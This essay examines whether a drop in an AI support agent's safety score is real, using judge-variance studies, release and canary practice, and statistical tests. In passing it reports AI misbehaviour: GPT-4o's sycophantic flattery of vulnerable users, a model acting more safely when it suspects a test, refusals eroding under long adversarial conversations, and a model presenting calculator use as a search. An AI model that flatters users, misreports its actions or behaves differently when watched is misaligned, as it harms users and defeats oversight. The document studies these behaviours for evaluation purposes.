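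Rewording a safety policy can change a judge's verdicts more than it should. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave judges rewritten versions of a policy, and 2.9% to 7.4% of items switched between pass and fail. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number or notes about a review committee, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. On the shop's 400 cases, that would be 10 to 42 verdicts. If the shop's cases flip as easily, adding a version number to the top of E2's rubric could cause the whole drop from 97% to 94%.

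Judges can also fail to change their verdicts when the definition of safety changes. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with altered definitions. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%. They also did about as well with no definition as with the ordinary one.

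The judges seem to have understood the new definitions. When Alloula and colleagues asked them to sort the same prompts into "class 1" and "class 2", with the same criteria but no mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most could also apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports are unsafe. Most likely, judges use the idea of safety they learned in training when the rubric contradicts it.

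This matters less for some rules than for others. A $100 refund limit probably doesn't conflict with anything a judge learned about safety, so the shop's judge may well apply it. A pharmacy that wants its agent to discuss drug doses is more likely to have trouble. The study mainly graded users' requests rather than agents' actions, and it changed the definition rather than the judge. Still, if judges rely partly on their training, a new judge could apply a different standard even when the rubric is unchanged.

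Changing the judge may affect results more for some kinds of harm than for others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges gave fairly similar ratings on violence. In another category, Claude Haiku differed from the other judges and rated most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. In the policy study, pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of identical items.

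Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude judge and a human who couldn't see its labels agreed closely on which responses gave harmful help, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This shows that a safety judge can be good, but it doesn't establish that the next version will be. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the same 3,150 responses. GPT-4o called 417 of them unsafe and Haiku 478, a difference of just under two percentage points.

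That is close agreement for most purposes, but a release gate with a two-point margin would have almost no room left for a real change in the agent. Similar totals can also hide disagreements about individual responses.

A score can mislead even when the judge and rubric haven't changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that apologetic language can flip judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. If version 8's reworded prompt made the agent apologise less, its score could fall without any change in what it does with customers' money.

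### An excuse to dismiss bad news

One objection to checking the evaluator first is that it gives developers an excuse to dismiss bad results. Just before a release, a team with a safety score of 94% has a motive to blame the judge, and it will nearly always be able to find something about the evaluator that has changed. Hardly anyone will question a score of 99% in the same way. A team that investigates only its bad scores will correct the errors that made its agent look less safe but miss those that made it look safer, so its safety record will look better than it should.

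This is a good objection to checking only after a drop. But a judge can also become more lenient, and then the check reveals violations that the score hides. Suppose version 8 really commits 25 violations instead of 10, and E2 catches only a third of them while wrongly failing 1% of the harmless cases. The formula gives about 12 failures and a pass rate of 97%, the same as last month. A gate that compared the two scores would release version 8. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes the general problem that safety metrics can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain.

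Zhang, Yang and Sunkavalli measured ten judge replacements on their main tasks. Five made the grading more lenient, four made it stricter, and the direction of Gemma's effect was unclear. If safety judges behave similarly, a team that checks the evaluator only after a score drops will miss about half of the changes, including all those that hide a real regression.

The team should therefore check the evaluator because it has changed, whatever the new score is. When E2 arrived, the shop could have compared it with E1 on an anchor set or on version 7's stored transcripts, before version 8 had a score that anyone wanted to explain away. The result would be much harder to dismiss as an excuse.

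Even proof that E2 is stricter wouldn't rule out a regression in version 8, because the evaluator and the agent may both have changed. For example, E2 might account for seven of the twelve extra failures and version 8 for the other five, one of which could be a $180 refund to someone who hadn't verified their identity.

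## The case for letting human judgement and live use overrule the score

Even a perfect evaluator can grade only the cases it receives. Someone on the shop's team had to think of each of the 400 cases, and an agent could pass them all and then harm a customer in a way nobody imagined. Supporters of the third view therefore argue that a good score isn't enough to justify a release. They think objections from people who have tried the candidate, or evidence from real customers, should be enough to stop a version that scored well. They would also let people who have read the transcripts approve a version that scored badly for a trivial reason.

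### GPT-4o in April 2025

The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed such updates at the time. Offline evaluations, which used stored test questions, covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Expert testers also talked to each candidate in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and tracked their ratings and usage.

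The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, though their concern was more about tone and style than about sycophancy. But employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users, and had set up a channel to discuss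 its sycophancy before the release. None of OpenAI's evaluations for launch decisions measured sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

OpenAI went ahead with the release because its metrics were good, despite its testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that users reported, including one that praised a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

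OpenAI then committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and began adding sycophancy tests to its launch reviews. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

The episode is good evidence that people can notice a problem that a test suite misses. It is weaker evidence for trusting live use, because the A/B test was live use and it favoured the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users who received HH were more likely to come back every day. The test measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. Some users stayed loyal to GPT-4o long afterwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested when OpenAI set the model's retirement for February 13, 2026, partly because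 they found the newer model cold.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding, but GG was also sycophantic. The shop would face a similar problem if it fell back on version 7, which fails 12 safety cases itself.

HH had passed its safety evaluations, and the testers' unease was a reason to stop it, so the episode also provides no evidence about overruling a bad score. A team that wants to release version 8 despite its 94% will need other evidence.

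### Faults in the serving system

A model can pass every test and still answer badly in production because of bugs in the systems that serve it. In August 2025 users began complaining about Claude's answers, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in those systems.

The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

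The second bug, a misconfiguration, made servers occasionally choose very unlikely tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. A compiler fault sometimes made the shortcut lose the most probable token. This depended on details such as how many requests a server was processing together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

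Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small canary groups, but the bugs still reached users. Anthropic says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which helped to hide the damage from the evaluations. It adds that the evaluations were noisy and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users hadn't reported. The miss is less surprising given that a bug hitting 0.8% of requests would affect about three of the shop's 400 cases if each took one request, and none if the team ran its tests on separate servers.

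Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The postmortem concerns quality and reports no safety failures, but a safety test that never runs on the production servers would also miss problems that occur only there.

Claude Code's problems in the spring of 2026 support this view less clearly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a new line in the system prompt limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, normally, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt to test the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Live use exposed the fault, but a better test suite would have caught it before release, a conclusion that supporters of the gate would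 welcome.

The caching bug was harder to test for because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff. Many of those staff were using different builds from the public's (InfoQ, 2026).

### Why live behaviour differs from test behaviour

A test suite sends every version the same requests, but users change their requests based on the answers they get. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example to show how this can make the better model look worse. Two models each receive 100 routine requests to draft an email, and both write a usable draft 90% of the time. But the new model writes excellent drafts more often, and users who get one come back with something harder, such as a sensitive message to their team.

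In the second round, the old model receives 80 routine requests and 10 hard ones, while the new model receives 10 routine requests and 80 hard ones. The two models do equally well on routine requests, but on hard ones 70% of the new model's drafts are usable, compared with 30% of the old model's. Yet the new model's overall success rate in that round is lower, at 72% compared with 83%.

Li splits a live difference like this into two parts. Write $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ for the share of requests of type $x$ that the old and new models receive, and $r_0(x)$ and $r_1(x)$ for their success rates on that type. For the second round,

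$$\sum_x p_1 r_1 - \sum_x p_0 r_0 = \sum_x p_0\,(r_1 - r_0) + \sum_x (p_1 - p_0)\,r_1.$$

The first sum on the right compares the models on the same requests, as an offline test does, and equals +4.4 percentage points. The second measures the effect of the changed requests and equals −15.6 points. A live comparison would therefore show a loss of about 11 points for a model that is at least as good at everything.

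The same could happen with safety. If customers trust version 8 with bigger refund disputes, live violations might rise even though it handles every kind of dispute better than version 7 did. In that case, an offline comparison would be fairer. Li's numbers are made up, so they show only that such a reversal is possible, not how often it happens.

Live conversations can also run much longer than test conversations. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tried 180 attack scenarios on an agent twice, once with a limit of four turns and once with ten. With the higher limit, the share of unsafe outcomes rose from 43.3% to 49.4% overall, and from 62.9% to 80.0% in scenarios designed to expose instability over time. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested conversations of up to 101 turns and found that a model may refuse a harmful request at first and become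 less consistent as the user keeps trying. Both papers used automated attackers, which are more persistent than most of the shop's customers, so the size of these effects in ordinary use is unknown.

Live tools are harder to reproduce than long conversations. An agent may depend on files, web pages and services that change constantly and sometimes break. If the test gives an unreleased agent access to the real ones, the agent may cause the harm that the team wanted to predict. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes.

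### How well offline scores predict production

The most direct measurement comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. A judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the same judge counted them in real traffic to check how accurate the forecast had been. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations.

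Williams and colleagues compared this replay method with the company's "Challenging Prompts", which had previously led models to misbehave and are similar to what many teams would put in a release gate. For kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while replay did so 92% of the time.

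That 54% is the strongest number in favour of this view, because a worse score on a respectable safety test was almost no help in predicting whether live behaviour would get worse. It may rest on few comparisons, though, since 7 correct predictions out of 13 would give 54%, and 12 out of 13 would give 92%.

Replay also has limits. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the results for only one model, GPT-5.4, and for that model replay did no better overall than a forecast that every rate would stay the same. It did do better in the categories that changed a lot. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulated setting didn't match production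 closely enough.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The method also can't reveal a mistake by the judge, since the same judge graded both the simulated and the production messages.

For agents, Williams and colleagues replaced the live tools with a language model that imitated them. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model had to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these additions and 49.5% with them, about what guessing would produce. The trial covered coding agents that OpenAI's staff used, whereas the shop would have to imitate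 a payments system.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out what a team needs to know before it can rely on the score by itself. Agreement between the judge and human graders isn't enough. The team needs a record of past changes to its agent, with the effect of each on the score and on live results. Let $X$ be the measured change in the score and $\tau_Y$ the true change in the live result, where positive is better. For an accepted risk $\alpha$, the team releases a candidate without a live test only if

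$$P(\tau_Y \le 0 \mid X = x) \le \alpha,$$

rejects it only if $P(\tau_Y > 0 \mid X = x) \le \alpha$, and runs a live test in all other cases.

Schultzberg illustrates this with an imaginary support agent whose score accounts for 60% of the variation in live results between changes. With his numbers, if the score dropped three points, as the shop's did, there would still be about a 10% chance that live results had improved. If the score accounted for only 20% of the variation, the chance would be about 31%. How seriously the shop should take its drop therefore depends partly on how closely its score tracks live results, which it has never measured.

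On real data the relationship can be weak. Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 past changes from the archive of Upworthy, a media site, and it sent all of them to a live test. These data concern product results, not safety, so they are a reason for caution about the general method but don't show how weak the relationship is for safety scores. Schultzberg adds that a team that releases on scores alone can no longer tell whether the scores still predict anything. He proposes sending a random share of approved releases through a live test anyway.

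### Canary releases

A canary release is the usual way to run such a test without exposing everyone. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. Running both at the same time matters a great deal, because a team that compared this week's live score with last month's could easily blame the new version for ordinary drift. In the ChatGPT data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that.

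*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5 to 10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back at once if results decline. Suppose the shop's agent has 2,000 conversations a day. A canary with 5% of the traffic for two days would cover $n = 200$ of them. If a violation occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the probability of seeing it at least once is

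$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a violation that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, this is about 18%. The canary would probably finish without a case, and the shop would then expect two a day after the full release. But a fault that affected one conversation in 20 would almost certainly appear. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes the canary phase as a search for catastrophic failures, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaves finer comparisons to later stages with more users. A larger canary would catch more faults, but it would also hurt more people if the version is bad. New Relic, a monitoring company, attributes this trade-off to the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič.

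Agents need a stricter canary release than ordinary software does, because they can take actions that a rollback won't undo, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises documents. For other agents, the team can restrict what the candidate may do as well as how many people it serves. The shop could, for instance, require a person to approve every refund while version 8 is on trial.

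The same paper requires a stop condition, someone with the authority to stop, and a candidate that doesn't change during the canary, so that the team is watching the same agent it tested. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists possible triggers for an automatic rollback, including alerts about leaked data and an abnormal pattern of tool calls. None of those triggers would have caught HH, because its fault was in what it told people.

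### Scoring a sample of live traffic

After the full release, a team can keep scoring a random sample of conversations. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) argues that live traffic becomes the benchmark at this stage, since usage keeps changing. Sampling can show slow drift and measure rates far too low for a test suite to measure.

OpenAI's later work gives an idea of the scale. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. In a suite of 400 typical conversations, a problem at that rate would most likely not appear at all. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it meant about 560,000 people. (The figure describes the users' condition, and doesn't show that the model caused it.)

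Sampling live conversations can still miss problems that nobody thought to look for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress. Emails from users to the company's leaders were among the first warnings. A judge that scores live traffic, like a test suite, finds only the faults it was set up to find, and it repeats any errors it made before release. Someone also has to read conversations without looking for a particular fault, and privacy rules have to allow that.

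With sampling, the team finds a harm only after it has reached a customer. It can trace the cause faster if it records the model, prompt and tools in use, along with every tool call and permission check, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends.

### Inconsistent impressions and exposed users

Critics of this view object that impressions are inconsistent. OpenAI says that only some of its testers felt HH was off and that none explicitly flagged sycophancy, but employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one team did name the problem. OpenAI also doesn't report how many earlier updates felt slightly off to someone and then caused no trouble, so we can't tell whether the testers had good judgement or were lucky once. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, writes that weird models are common and that it can be very hard to pin down what is wrong with one. Users' complaints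 are no clearer. Anthropic says in both of its postmortems that it had trouble telling early reports from the usual variation in feedback.

The other objection is that live testing experiments on people who didn't agree to it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update. Even a canary release to 1% of them would have exposed five million people, some of them unwell, to the new version.

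Supporters can answer the first objection by treating an impression as a reason to investigate. If OpenAI had held HH back, it could have built a sycophancy test to check its testers' concern. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The shop could make its reviewers' impressions more reliable by giving two of them unlabelled transcripts from versions 7 and 8 and checking how often they agree. People can also support complaints with data. InfoQ describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

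In answer to the second objection, every release exposes users, and a canary exposes fewer of them at first. If the shop releases version 8 to everyone, version 8 will handle 4,000 conversations in the first two days, instead of 200 with a canary. A team can also ask for volunteers, as OpenAI planned to do with an opt-in "alpha" phase.

This argument is convincing for harms the shop can put right, such as a refund it shouldn't have paid, but much less so for harms it can't undo, such as a leak of a customer's medical details. Even one such leak is unacceptable, so a candidate that has already leaked data in an offline test shouldn't be put into a canary release.

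The reply is also a better argument for stopping a release than for approving one. Wrongly holding back version 8 delays the shop by a few days, while wrongly approving it harms customers. The reviewers could read all 24 failed transcripts in an afternoon and see which involved money paid to a stranger and which only broke a rule about wording. But reading them wouldn't show whether version 8 really fails more often than version 7 or just had bad luck on those 400 cases.

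## Is the drop larger than chance?

Version 7 failed 12 of the shop's 400 cases and version 8 failed 24. If the team reran both versions, it would probably get slightly different numbers, and another 400 equally good cases would change them again. Before looking for the cause of the drop, it's worth working out how often chance alone would produce one this large.

### Cases, runs and grades

The scores depend partly on chance. If the team had written a different 400 test cases, they might have included fewer of the disputes that version 8 handles badly. The agent's behaviour and the judge's grades also vary from run to run.

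Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from sampling the cases from the noise in a model's answers. If a team runs each of $N$ cases $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{cases}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}$ measures how much the chance of failure differs from case to case and $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ how much the result varies on the same case. More cases shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only the second. A team could run the same 400 cases a thousand times and still not know how the agent would do on others.

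| Source of variation | More cases | More runs of each case |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases the team wrote | reduce it | no effect |
| The agent's behaviour from run to run | reduce it | reduce it |
| The judge's grades from one reading to the next | reduce it | reduce it, if the judge grades every run |
| How strict the chosen judge is overall | no effect | no effect |

A single run of the suite can't show which source of chance error matters most. An agent that always fails the same 24 of the 400 cases and an agent with a 6% chance of failing each case would get similar scores from one run, with similar standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance). Ten runs would leave the first agent's standard error unchanged but cut the second's by about two-thirds.

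In Wang's data, which cover more than 100,000 pairs of models, noise from run to run was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions, so repeating runs helped a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison with one run and separate samples could detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Averaging over runs lowered that threshold to 8 points, as did pairing the questions, which the shop's example shows below. Doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4. These tests all had right and wrong answers, and an agent's refusals and refunds may vary more or less than its code does.

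Run-to-run noise can easily exceed a small difference between versions. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library for such tests, a model scored twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. A team can measure this noise with a null test like the one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference is noise. The shop could run version 7 twice, grade both runs with E2 and count how many cases get a different verdict.

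Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), on which much of the later guidance builds, recommends sampling more answers to get a steadier score. It advises against lowering the agent's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. This advice is clearly right for a release decision, because at a lower temperature the shop would be testing an agent that no customer will use.

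Whether to treat the choice of cases as a source of chance depends on what the team wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the shop wants to know whether version 8 pays out the $180 in one particular case, only the variation between runs matters. If it wants to know how version 8 will treat customers, the choice of cases matters too, and the interval must be wider. On one science benchmark, NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

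Adding cases or runs doesn't correct errors that come from the judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges grade 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and all factors involving the judge, including strictness, accounted for 73%. An ordinary confidence interval omits this variance, so adding cases only narrows the interval around the average score one judge would give. In Messing's test on a different dataset, 95% confidence intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time with 2,000 items. On the safety data, using three judges and three wordings of their instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

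These corrected intervals include the variation expected from judges the team never used. They are therefore too wide when one judge grades both versions, because much of that judge's strictness cancels out in the comparison. The shop changed evaluators between the two scores, so it can't assume that differences in strictness cancel out.

Messing also shows that an interval can be too narrow when it reflects only reruns. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 tasks, publishes such intervals, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

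### Twelve failures against twenty-four

The simplest calculation treats the shop's two results as separate samples. The drop is 3.0 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{400} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{400}} \approx 0.0146,$$

or 1.46 points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 5.9 points. (If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true difference.) The interval excludes zero, but only just, and another respectable method disagrees. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally likely to fail, and by convention a result is significant if it is below 0.05.

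Neither calculation uses the fact that both versions were tested on the same 400 cases. If the team kept version 7's verdict on each case, and not just the total, it can compare the two versions case by case.

| | Version 8 passed | Version 8 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 passed | 371 | 17 |
| Version 7 failed | 5 | 7 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 22 cases on which the versions differed. If neither version were worse, each of these cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 17 to 5 is then

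$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{22}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22} \approx 0.017.$$

The paired interval also uses the 22 flips:

$$\frac{17-5}{400} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{22 - 12^2/400}}{400} \approx 0.030 \pm 0.023,$$

or about 0.7 to 5.3 points. The drop is the same as before, but the evidence that it isn't luck is stronger.

Pairing helps because some cases are hard for any version. For two versions $A$ and $B$,

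$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B),$$

and the covariance is positive when both tend to fail the same cases. Seven cases defeated both versions here, and they drop out of the comparison. The standard error falls from 1.46 to 1.16 points. To get the same precision from separate samples, the shop would have needed about 630 cases for each version.

The overlap between the two versions' failures can matter more than the totals. If version 8 had failed all 12 cases that version 7 failed, plus 12 more, the p-value would be about 0.0005. If none of version 8's 24 failures were among those 12 cases, it would be about 0.065. The pass rates would be 97% and 94% either way, so someone who sees only the pass rates can't run the better test.

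A p-value of 0.017 is evidence against chance as the whole explanation for the drop, but a stricter E2 could still account for all of it. If so, testing more cases would keep lowering the p-value without helping the team find the cause.

Nor does pairing make 400 cases a large sample. If a share $d$ of cases flip and the true drop is $\Delta$, the number of cases needed to detect it 80% of the time is roughly

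$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{d - \Delta^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With 5.5% of cases flipping, as they did here, the shop would need about 1,070 cases to detect a real two-point drop that reliably. With 400, it would detect one about 40% of the time. The team should account for this when it sets a release margin, since it can't enforce a two-point limit with a test that usually misses drops of that size.

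Official guidance only partly covers this question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It notes that the number of items affects statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and that evaluators can check power with a calculation like the one above. It also says that every version in a comparison should face the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. The shop has broken this rule. The document does not cover interpreting results or testing agents. For those it refers readers to other documents, including the draft guide on which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026.

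### Small samples and near-duplicate cases

The usual intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They deliberately give no exact cut-off, and point out that a large benchmark doesn't help if the team splits it into small parts and reads each one separately.

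The shop would have this problem as soon as it looked at a single type of risk. Suppose a category has 50 cases and version 8 fails one of them. The failure rate is 2%, and the usual formula gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. It is just as easy to compute and shows how uncertain an estimate from 50 cases is. For comparing two models on the same small set of questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing of the models' results.

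Except for those built for clusters, these methods also assume that the cases are independent. But test writers often produce several versions of one scenario, such as the same refund demand in a polite, an angry and a tearful tone, and an agent that fails one will probably fail the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore resamples each question together with all its paraphrases to estimate uncertainty. According to *evalci*, standard errors that account for such groups can be more than three times as large as those that assume independence.

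In the worst case, the shop's 400 cases are 100 scenarios in four wordings each, and the four wordings always pass or fail together. The standard error would then double, and the paired interval would run from about −1.6 to 7.6 points. Since that interval includes zero, the drop would no longer be statistically significant.

### When no case fails

For severe harms, such as leaking a customer's medical details, a team hopes to see no failures. But the usual formula for a confidence interval is useless in that case, because it gives an interval of zero width, as if the team had proved that the agent never leaks anything.

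There is a simple replacement, which uses the same probability as the canary example. The highest failure rate $p$ that would still produce a clean result in $n$ independent cases 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no leaks in 400 cases, the true rate could still be about $3/400 = 0.75\%$. At 2,000 conversations a day, that would be 15 leaks a day. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the shop would need 3,000 clean cases, and running the same 400 cases eight times wouldn't count as 3,000.

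The limit also applies only to conversations like those in the test, and leaks that the judge missed aren't in the count at all.

Significance tests have almost no power to detect severe failures that occur only once or twice. If version 7 leaks nothing and version 8 leaks one customer's records, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. Five new leaks with no improvements give a p-value of about 0.06, and it takes six to get below 0.05. Waiting for significance would be a serious mistake, because one leak confirmed by a person reading the transcript is enough to show that version 8 can leak data. The team then only has to estimate how often it does so.

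### False alarms across many categories

Splitting the 400 cases into eight types of risk gives the shop eight chances of a false alarm. Suppose version 8 is no worse than version 7 at anything, and each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%.$$

Half of these chance differences would look like improvements, so the probability of at least one apparent regression is about 18%. With 20 categories, it would be about 40%. Adding evaluators or checking a live score every day increases false alarms in the same way.

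The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the limit by the number of tests. For eight categories, a p-value has to be below $0.05/8 \approx 0.006$ before the team treats it as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it also makes real drops much harder to detect. In a category of 50 cases with no improvements, six new failures would be significant without the correction. With it, there would have to be nine, which is an 18-point drop in the category's score.

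It makes more sense to name two or three critical categories in advance, correct for multiple comparisons among those, and treat odd results in the others as a reason to read transcripts. The correction doesn't replace pairing. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which models performed better held up only when the analysis accounted for both pairing and multiple comparisons.

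Teams can also create this problem by rewording the prompt after each failed test and submitting the first version that passes, since that version passed partly by luck. Messing estimates the size of this effect on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models with a chess-style rating. With a single judge, a developer who tried 27 variants and reported only the best could gain about 56 rating points from noise. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced that gain to 32.

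### Cases that get worse under a stable average

The average score can stay the same while the agent gets worse at some things and better at others. If version 8 had failed 10 cases that version 7 passed and passed 10 that version 7 failed, both would score 97%, and McNemar's test would show no difference. Yet the new failures might be more serious than the improvements, for example if the agent had started issuing refunds to strangers but had become more polite when refusing requests.

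Updates to real models cause this kind of churn. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. But by Cacioli's measure, the newer Llama did reliably worse than its predecessor on 10.3% of the questions, and the newer Qwen on 12.7%. Llama did worse in physics and Qwen in law, while each improved in the other subjects.

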